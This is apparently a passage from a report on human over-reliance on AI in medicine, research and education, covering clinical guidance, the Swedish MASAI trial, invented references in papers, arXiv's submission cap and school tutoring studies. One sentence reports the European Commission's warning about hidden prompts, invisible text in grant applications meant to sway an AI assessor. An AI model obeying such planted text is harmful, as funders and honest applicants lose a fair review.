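A professional society can be more specific about the mistakes its members may make. The British Society of Echocardiography represents people who examine the heart with ultrasound. After a systematic review of the research and discussions with patients, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out the society's position in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*. They rated each use of AI on a nine-level scale of technology readiness, from early research at the low levels to real-world use at level 9.

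| Use of AI | Readiness level |
|---|---|
| Predicting busy periods and scheduling appointments | 1–2 |
| Drafting or checking reports | 1–2 |
| Predicting a patient's future risk | 1–5 |
| Identifying disease | 2–9 |
| Guiding the operator to a usable image | 9 |
| Making common measurements of the heart | 9 |

Such a table helps a department choose which tasks to use AI for, a choice the American guidance leaves to each hospital. The low ratings may soon be out of date, particularly those for reports, because general-purpose language models already write summaries well, but the society plans regular updates. A high rating means only that a kind of tool is established, so a department still has to test the product it buys.

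Bennett and colleagues give a good reason to use the automated measurements. Doctors often rely on the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. People measuring it can disagree by up to 14 percentage points either way, and a misjudged value can needlessly delay chemotherapy for a patient whose drugs may damage the heart. A department that rejected a more consistent tool because it sometimes errs might do its patients a disservice.

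The society also describes automation bias, deskilling and "operator's dropout" as problems that arise when people rely on such tools too much. In operator's dropout, operators who do not have to stay engaged with the AI become more likely to let errors through than those who regularly intervene. Image guidance carries a different risk. It lets people with little training record a heart scan, which could help where specialists are scarce, but a novice may not recognise a poor image or an obvious abnormality, and so may be unable to supervise the task.

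Studies have found that AI shortens scans, which tempts managers to book more patients. But when image quality is poor, the tools need more corrections and measurement takes longer. If a department cut every appointment by ten minutes, it would take time away from the patients whose results most need checking. Bennett and colleagues note that many centres already have built-in automation and still use appointments of 45 to 60 minutes. They advise caution about claims of higher productivity until there is better evidence from the NHS.

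The statement also warns that the accuracy figures vendors supply can mislead when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate but finds none of the patients who have it. A department should ask what share of patients with the disease the tool found, and what share of its positive results were right.

The society's remedies are more conventional than its diagnosis. It recommends training in data literacy and in interpreting AI output, quality assurance, and leaving final decisions to health professionals. Patients in its discussion groups asked that staff stay competent enough to cope when the AI is wrong or unavailable. But the statement, like the American guidance, includes no test of whether professionals who make the final decision catch errors. A department could base such a test on the society's idea of operator's dropout,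 by comparing how many planted measurement errors people find when they have to adjust each measurement themselves with how many they find when they only approve it.

### NHS and World Health Organization guidance

NHS guidance pays more attention to the conditions in which clinicians use AI. The 2022 report from Health Education England explains that the clinical setting, where AI fits in the workflow and how it presents information can all affect how much biases distort a decision. Hospitals can therefore do more than tell staff to stay alert. If clinicians accept too many wrong outputs, a manager can change when the advice appears or how much time clinicians have to consider it. The report does not say what rate of wrong acceptance should prompt such a change. People consulted for the report also saw a gap in clinical training on cognitive biases, whether or not AI is involved. The NHS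 England guidance on AI scribes, described earlier, gives a firm rule about checking notes but also depends on how well people check them.

The World Health Organization's guidance on large multi-modal models, first published in January 2024, covers AI systems that work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. It warns that automation bias may lead clinicians and patients to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or to hand over difficult choices they should make themselves. It also recommends that governments require independent audits once a model is in large-scale use. An outside auditor has less reason than the hospital or vendor to report favorable results, which is an advantage over a voluntary scheme. But the recommended audits cover matters such as data protection and human rights, so they would measure reliance only if a government added it.

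### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from deployments of particular tools. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites in Sweden to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

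Hernström and colleagues reported the detection rates and workload in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues followed in *The Lancet* in January 2026 with two years of data on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
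| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared. Screening with AI therefore found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without increasing the rate of false alarms.

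The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that the AI workflow reduces them. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything below a 20% increase as no worse than standard screening, and the AI workflow met that criterion.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening anyway, so AI only brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have harmed the woman, and she would have been treated unnecessarily. Needless treatment is a particular worry for cancers that have not spread beyond the place where they began, which made up 23 of the extra cancers. Further screening rounds are needed to tell how much of the gain is earlier treatment of dangerous cancers.

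Several features of the workflow probably limited over-reliance. The AI could not clear a mammogram without a radiologist, even when its score was low, and it could not recall a woman for further tests by itself. A second radiologist also read mammograms with high scores, so human attention was greatest where a missed cancer was most likely. But the trial tested the workflow as a whole, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed.

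It also did not directly measure how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. A radiologist who sees a low score may search less carefully, as readers seemed to do in the small eye-tracking study described earlier. If this had happened on a large scale without any offsetting gain, interval cancers should have risen, and they did not. But extra detections among high-scoring mammograms could have offset extra misses among low-scoring ones. A screening service can check for this by counting interval cancers separately for each score and comparing radiologists' performance with and without AI on similar mammograms.

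A hospital cannot simply apply the same arrangement to other tools. The trial used one system for one narrow task, with radiologists who read mammograms routinely. Breast screening also has the unusual advantage that many missed cancers eventually become apparent and a registry can count them. When an AI scribe leaves tonsillitis out of a letter, the hospital may never learn of the error, so it would have to look for such errors through audits.

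## Guidance in scientific research

Invented references are the best-documented sign of over-reliance on AI in research, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. They get into a paper when an author asks an LLM for supporting literature and copies the references without checking them.

Other forms of over-reliance are harder to see. Researchers may accept a faulty analysis because the code runs. For example, if an AI combines a table of patients with a table that has two laboratory results for each patient, the code may list every patient twice without an error message, which makes the study look twice as large. A difference with a p-value of 0.13 (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) then seems to have a p-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A team may also publish a result that none of its members can explain, so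 nobody can say when it would no longer hold. Even if each research group uses AI well, many groups may choose questions that suit it and neglect the rest.

### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections of journal articles and preprints (papers posted before peer review). A small share of titles had always failed to match, for reasons such as formatting errors, and that share was stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researchers counted only the later rise as invented references. By August 2025, these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The estimated total for all four collections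 in 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend up to August continued.

Far more papers contain a handful of invented references among many real ones than consist mainly of invented ones, which suggests that the problem is widespread carelessness more than a few fraudulent authors. Review removes only some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, and they found that 85.3% of those in biology preprints were still there in the published versions.

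Reviewers at leading conferences also miss invented references. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, told its 2025 reviewers to flag them, and three to five reviewers read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, still found 100 invented references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher figure, with at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from the same year. GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand, whereas the higher figure comes from an automated search that also counts real titles with largely wrong lists of authors.

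*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. Even so, confirmed cases are rising, from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at one conference in that field. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

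How much invented references matter is disputed. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes and criticises NeurIPS's statement that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might, for example, have asked an LLM to format an incomplete reference to a real work. NeurIPS's point is fair for any single paper, but an invented reference shows that nobody checked it, and readers may reasonably wonder what else nobody checked. Counts of invented references also leave out real papers that an LLM has summarised wrongly, which may do more harm because a database search will not reveal the errors.

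### The European Commission's advice

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) warn about both problems and tell researchers to check what each source says as well as whether it exists. The guidelines, which reached their third version in May 2026, are not binding and give separate advice to researchers, research organisations and funders.

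Researchers remain responsible for everything they publish, and an AI cannot be an author. They should disclose substantial uses of AI, such as reviewing literature, interpreting data or forming hypotheses, but need not disclose basic editing. The Commission stresses cross-validation of automated data analysis because users cannot see how a model reached its answer. It also notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs, so researchers should aim for results that others can reproduce.

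Research organisations should train staff at every career level, particularly in verifying output, and monitor how staff use AI. Where possible, they should provide tools that keep unpublished data under the organisation's control. They should also make it safe to disclose AI use. The Commission cites research suggesting that readers may score a text lower once they know AI helped to write it, which gives honest authors a reason not to disclose it.

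Funders should ask applicants to declare substantial use of AI without putting them at a disadvantage for it. Funders may use AI to improve their own processes, but not to assess the scientific content of a proposal. The 2026 version also warns funders about *hidden prompts*, instructions that an applicant hides in a document, for instance as invisible text, to push an AI towards a favourable assessment.

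Most of this is sound advice for a single researcher or institution, but the Commission does not explain how an organisation could measure whether its researchers catch AI errors. It also does not ask funders to monitor whether many groups are moving towards the same questions, although funders see proposals from all of them.

### How a funder and a conference enforce their rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, can refuse to consider an application or withdraw funding. NIH (2025) said in its policy notice that some researchers had used AI to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. The table compares its rules with the Commission's advice and with the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026).

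| | Writing with AI | Reviewing with AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Allowed, if authors disclose substantial use | Reviewers should avoid substantial use | None |
| NIH | Allowed for limited help, but not for developing substantial parts of an application | Banned for written critiques | AI detection, rejection, possible loss of the grant and referral for misconduct |
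| NeurIPS | Allowed; authors describe AI when it is an important or unusual part of the method | Reviewers may not share papers with unapproved LLMs | Rejection; revoked publication for some ethics breaches |

NIH (2026) has since explained when careless use of AI may become misconduct. Presenting invented references as real could count as fabricating data, if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. NIH also said it does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices.

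An invented reference is better evidence than the output of an AI detector, because an author wrongly accused of inventing a reference can produce the paper. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of applications that people wrote themselves, 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants will come under suspicion, and they may have no way to prove their innocence.

Other conferences have already imposed heavy penalties. The language-technology conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, after software flagged their references and senior reviewers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Those papers must go through the normal resubmission process. EACL, a related conference, will screen every paper submitted for 2027. The machine-learning conference ICML penalized 398 reviewers who had broken rules on LLM use that they had agreed to, rejecting 497 submissions linked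 to them, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). NeurIPS requires people to do most of the writing in its position papers and may reject the work of authors who break that rule.

Preprint servers have also become stricter. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they post unchecked LLM output, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

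Such penalties should make authors check their references, but they may also make invented references less useful as a warning sign. Once authors run the same screening software before they submit, a paper's references can all be correct even though nobody has examined its analysis.

### More papers, narrower topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature*, used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics shrank, by about 5% according to the *Nature* version, because AI-assisted work tended to move towards areas with the most data.

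These differences do not show what AI would do for a typical scientist. Researchers who are already productive and have large laboratories may be more likely to adopt AI. The data also cover several eras of AI, so many of the papers used methods older than LLMs.

More recently, Zhao and colleagues studied researchers whose papers contain invented references. Before 2023, these researchers had published much less than others who wrote similar papers, but by 2025 they had caught up. Relative to that comparison group, their output roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. Part of this may be ordinary career growth, since they started with less experience. Their references also favoured scientists who were already prominent, apparently among the real references as well as the invented ones. LLMs may therefore be narrowing what researchers read as well as what they study.

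Each scientist can act sensibly and still contribute to the narrowing. Suppose ten groups can each work on one of two equally important questions. With AI, a group has a 30% chance of answering the first question but only a 10% chance of answering the second, so every group that wants a publication chooses the first. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, so on average 0.97 questions are answered. If five groups worked on each question, the probabilities would be 83% and 41%, and on average 1.24 questions would be answered. Crowding onto the first question is even less productive if all ten groups use the same AI and it fails in the same way for each of them.

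### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned of such narrowing in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They drew on psychological research showing that people often mistake knowledge held by others in their community for their own. Scientists who treat AI as a trusted partner may make the same mistake, in three ways:

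- *Explanatory depth*: they believe they understand something better than they do, perhaps because an AI predicts it well.
- *Exploratory breadth*: they believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI can test.
- *Objectivity*: they believe the AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

Messeri and Crockett feared that AI would lead scientists to produce more but understand less. For example, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with an LLM can run thousands of surveys overnight. If all psychologists do this, they may gradually forget the questions that written answers cannot settle, such as how people behave when they are frightened.

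Long before AI, scientists depended on knowledge they could not check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Relying on AI may differ because each part of that experiment had someone who understood it and could answer questions about it, and an analysis by AI may not.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model can aid understanding even if nobody can follow its inner workings, and that the evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes matters more. For example, a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help because doctors already know a good deal about how the disease relates to the skin's appearance. Her argument seems right, though it supports Messeri and Crockett's concern about fields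 that lack such evidence.

Prachee Avasthi makes a more practical case for fast, AI-assisted work. Avasthi (2026) writes that it is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Messeri and Crockett doubt that people judge the results well, but they argue from earlier psychology and did not measure scientists who use AI. A study could test this by asking researchers to rate how well they understand one of their own AI-assisted results, explain it in writing without AI, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell much further than they do for results obtained without AI, that would be evidence of the illusion.

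### Machine-checked proof

The case for relying heavily on AI is strongest in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof. *Lean* is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

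With a check this good, even an unreliable AI becomes useful. As before, let *p* be the AI's error rate and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. If the check never rejects a correct proof, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The figures in the table are illustrative.

| AI's error rate | Errors the check catches | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
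| 10% | 70% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.09% |

An AI that is wrong nine times out of ten, with a nearly perfect check, gives far more trustworthy results than an AI that is usually right, with a reviewer who misses three errors in ten. Running Lean also takes few resources compared with an expert's time, so it easily passes the earlier test of whether a check is worth doing.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The formal statement should be that for every number *n* there is such a pair above *n*. If the person forgets "above *n*", the pair 3 and 5 is enough to prove the statement, and Lean will accept the proof. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses. They also have to check which axioms the proof depends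 on, which Lean can list, because users can add their own.

The 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how the two kinds of checking fit together. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. It concerns polynomials *f* of degree *k* whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a variable is the average squared change in *f* when that variable flips. The conjecture states that there is a constant *C* such that every such polynomial that is not constant has a variable with

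influence ≥ (Var(*f*) / *k*)^*C*

where Var(*f*) is the variance of *f* over random inputs.

The order of the words matters because one constant *C* has to work for every polynomial. If a formal version let *C* depend on the polynomial, the statement would be trivial, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. It would be trivial because any nonconstant polynomial has a variable with some influence, and since Var(*f*)/*k* is less than 1, a large enough *C* makes the right-hand side smaller than that influence.

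The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists behind the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. With the certificate, nobody had to trust the AI's output or depend on a reviewer to check every step without tiring. Because experts also studied the proof after the AI found it, mathematicians have an argument they can explain and may be able to reuse elsewhere.

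### Where checking takes longer

Few other fields have anything like Lean. In most of them, a quick check covers only part of what can go wrong.

| What the AI produces | Quick check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A reference | Search a database | Whether the source supports the claim |
| A formal proof | Run Lean | Whether the statement says what its authors meant |
| A data analysis | Run it on simulated data | Whether the method suits the real data |
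| A candidate drug | Predict its properties by computer | Whether it helps patients |

Simulated data would expose the error with the duplicated patients. The researcher creates data with the same structure, including two laboratory results for each patient, but with no real effect. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound analysis should report an effect in about 5% of runs, while code that counts everyone twice would report an effect in about 17%. This check takes minutes and works even for someone who cannot follow every line of the code, but it will not reveal bias in the original measurements.

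A drug trial can take years, so researchers cannot let AI guess freely and rely on quick tests to weed out its mistakes. A laboratory that can test 20 compounds a month gains little from 10,000 suggestions unless the AI also ranks them well. In fields where testing is this slow, it makes sense to rely on AI much more for ideas about what to test than for conclusions about what works.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

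Human checks can also become a bottleneck when there are too many papers. In September 2024, arXiv received 20,569 submissions. Two years later it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). With the same total time as before, its staff and volunteer moderators could spend only about half as long on each paper.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi, and nobody may have more than three active submissions at once.

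Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One likely reason, which the blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted, is that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. Five co-authors who take turns can still post ten papers a month. The limit also doesn't affect the many people who submit one or two papers each. It may still have slowed the growth, since one month's total doesn't show how many papers would have arrived without it.

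Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' available time. It also applies regardless of quality, so it delays an author with three careful papers but not one with two careless ones. Automated screening could do some of the moderators' work. Russinovich and colleagues checked the references in one conference's papers for about four cents a paper, and at that price arXiv could have screened all of October's submissions for around $1,700. People would still have to confirm the suspicious cases and decide whether the remaining papers belonged on the server, but they would have more time to do so.

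## Guidance in schools and universities

A correct proof is equally useful to a mathematician whoever wrote it, but a student learning to write proofs needs to search for one. AI can therefore prevent students from ever acquiring a skill, known as never-skilling, even when all its answers are right. A school has to test what its students can do without AI as well as check the AI's accuracy.

### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor

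The best-known experiment on this problem took place at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. The school had assigned pupils to these classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first reviewed a topic. Pupils then practised with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or with a tutor version. Finally, everyone sat a closed-book exam with problems much like the ones they had practised. Both AI tools used GPT-4. The tutor version also had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

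| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. The tutor's effect on exam scores was plausibly between a loss of 2.9 percentage points and a gain of 2.1. It therefore avoided most of the harm, but there is no clear evidence that it taught pupils more than their books did.

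When Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. To find out whether its mistakes had misled pupils, they compared problems it often got wrong with problems it seldom did. The chatbot's faulty reasoning greatly reduced practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Their estimates imply that an error-free chatbot would still have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, roughly two-thirds of the total drop, though the true figure could be zero. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes one source of harm but makes asking for the answer more tempting.

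Pupils did not notice the effect. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they had not. Schools that ask pupils whether AI helps them learn may therefore get overly positive answers.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other experiments have found gains in learning. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. Students with AI tutors gained about as much as those with human ones. The AI decided what to teach, planned lessons, taught them live and wrote practice problems. The chatbot in Turkey also had instructions to act as a tutor, but pupils could ask it for answers to problems that someone else had set.

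AI can also give feedback on learners' own work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations (SD) on most of the measured skills, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile.

Withholding answers is not always necessary. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. A worked solution can teach a method if the learner then has to apply the method to another problem.

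Even ordinary ChatGPT sometimes helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only one of two groups could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, although that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

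These gains are modest. The first test had only five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is more trustworthy.

Contractor and Reyes explain the result as a balance between two effects. AI can tutor students, so they learn more from each minute of reading. It can also write the essay, which gives students less reason to make an effort because their own work no longer improves what they submit. The chat logs fit this account. Most AI users asked for explanations, and their advantage on the test largely lasted. The 9% who had AI do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week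 later their unaided essays were no better. That 9% was only about seven students, and they chose to use AI this way.

Six experiments that Contractor and Reyes found provide better evidence because each randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. The table shows how much each kind of steering changed later test scores.

| How researchers steered learners | Change in later test scores |
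|---|---|
| Tutor that withheld answers (the Turkish experiment) | +0.18 SD |
| Structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Written guidance, first experiment | +0.22 SD |
| Required note-taking | +0.13 to 0.14 SD |
| Written guidance, second experiment | No gain, though learners pasted in fewer questions |
| Tutor that guided learners in steps | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

Four of the six attempts worked, but the last row shows the risk of buying a product because its supplier calls it a tutor. Note-taking is the cheapest remedy in the table and works with any chatbot, so a teacher could try it right away.

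Pupils may also benefit when only their tutor uses AI. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what to say next. The share of pupils who passed the end-of-lesson test rose from 62% to 66%, and the gain was largest for tutors with the lowest ratings. The tool cost roughly $20 per tutor per year. It did not measurably improve end-of-year exam results, possibly because the trial lasted only two months. But FutureEd reports on a Turkish experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in which pupils' engagement fell when their teachers were given AI. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish study, suspects that teachers used AI to produce materials with very little of their own input.

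### Effects over two years

Most experiments last hours or weeks, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

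The pupils decided when to start using AI, so this was not a randomised trial. Strömberg and colleagues compared how scores changed among pupils who had started using AI with how they changed among those who had not. This accounts for fixed differences between pupils, such as ability in mathematics, but not for other changes that happen around the time a pupil starts using AI. For example, a pupil who loses interest in school may begin to use AI for homework and would have done worse in exams anyway.

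Strömberg and colleagues report that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and still scored highly. AI users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little. This pattern is consistent with copying causing the harm, although pupils who are losing interest would also rush.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* also reports that homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes. If learning is proportional to time, a pupil with AI would have to learn 42% more per minute to learn the same amount. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI learned about 27% more than those without it in the same time. If the Chinese pupils had gained as much per minute, they would still have learned about 10% less in total (1.27 × 45/64 = 0.89). The two studies had different pupils, subjects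 and tests, so this is a rough illustration, but it suggests how AI can help in a timed session and still harm learning at home.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It also summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had received AI help later persisted less and did worse on tasks without it. As FutureEd cautions, the platform study does not establish how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

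A teacher who sees only homework marks would think the Chinese pupils were improving. Comparing their homework with their supervised work would reveal the problem within a few months, without AI-detection software.

### What official guidance asks for

England has the most specific rules for products. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department added standards on cognitive development in January 2026. By default, a product for learners should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should

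- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually;
- ask the learner to attempt a step or explain what they understand;
- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
- make it harder to switch to a mode that gives full solutions, or require a teacher's approval.

Asking for an attempt first is a form of cognitive forcing, which here protects learning as well as accuracy.

The product should also detect when learners ask it to do their work, for instance by clicking a button for the full solution, pasting in an answer or accepting a long automatic completion. Teachers should receive reports on how often each learner does this, how much work the system does for the learner and how long the learner uses it. The amount matters as well as the rate, because a pupil who asks for the full answer in 2 of 4 requests has a higher rate than one who does so in 10 of 40, but has handed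 over far less work.

Pupils can also become emotionally dependent on AI. The Department for Education expects products to monitor for signs of this, such as reluctance to end a session or repeated personal disclosures, and to notify the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. Products should avoid flattery, not present themselves as people, and have time limits that pupils cannot bypass.

The Turkish experiment gives some support to the rules on hints, but they are stricter than the evidence requires, since worked solutions also helped people learn mathematics. Reports on duration are hard to interpret, because a long session does not necessarily mean over-reliance. In the Chinese data, the pupils who rushed lost most. A pupil may also look independent after typing a token attempt to unlock the answer, or after doing the work with another chatbot at home, since the reports cover only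 the school's product. A teacher with 150 pupils who spends one minute a week on each pupil's report needs two and a half hours.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidance on generative AI in 2023. According to *Ready or not* (2026), a report by New Zealand's Education Review Office (ERO), UNESCO called on governments to do more to support and regulate the use of AI in schools. The guidance recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI tools in class. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that students develop skills first without generative AI, then with AI made for education, and then with general-purpose AI.

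| | Mainly for | Age or order of use | How it protects learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Suppliers | Suppliers state the intended age group | Hints first, and reports on work handed to AI |
| UNESCO | Governments and institutions | Minimum age of 13 | Institutions check that tools suit their educational purpose |
| OECD | Governments and others in education | Without AI, then educational AI, then general AI | Selective use, with tools designed alongside teachers |

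The OECD warns that students who outsource tasks to general-purpose AI produce better work without really learning more. Contractor and Reyes found that access to such a tool can still help, because many students use it for explanations. But the OECD's order of learning makes sense for basic skills, since students need some knowledge of a subject to ask useful questions and notice a bad answer.

In Australia, the Network for Quality Digital Education's *New report calls for urgent action on AI in schools* (2026) recommends adopting draft national standards for tools and helping students hand lower-order tasks to AI. Whether a task is lower-order depends on the student. Multiplication is a lower-order task for a physics student but not for an eight-year-old who is still learning it.

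### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia chose to give AI to older pupils through their schools. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private companies, began in September 2025. The plan for the first year covered about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, with vocational schools to follow. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s.

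Many pupils were already using chatbots for schoolwork, so the practical choice was whether to guide that use. The programme therefore included training for teachers. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version of its chatbot that answers pupils more often with questions than with solutions. This version resembles the tutor in the Turkish experiment, but as an all-purpose chatbot it has no teacher's notes on the exercise a pupil is doing. Giving access only to upper-secondary pupils fits the OECD's advice to build basic skills first.

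Estonia started the programme without trial results showing that its pupils would learn more. Usage figures don't measure learning, and the Turkish pupils' misjudgements are a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys. A useful evaluation would compare the unaided exam results of pupils who have the adapted chatbot with those of similar pupils who have an ordinary one. It would need to run for at least two years, because the Chinese pupils' losses took that long to appear in full. Since pupils can open another chatbot on their phones, the evaluation should also record whether they stop using the one that asks questions.

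### Supervised and open assessment

Universities have an additional problem, because they use marks to certify to others what a student can do. Medina's *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* describes an economics course at Brown University in which students averaged nearly 96% on a take-home midterm exam. The professor, Roberto Serrano, suspected that many had used AI and replaced the take-home final with a supervised one. The average fell to under 49%. The two exams covered different material and the second may have been harder, so AI use may not explain the whole gap. But the midterm average was far above the course's usual level.

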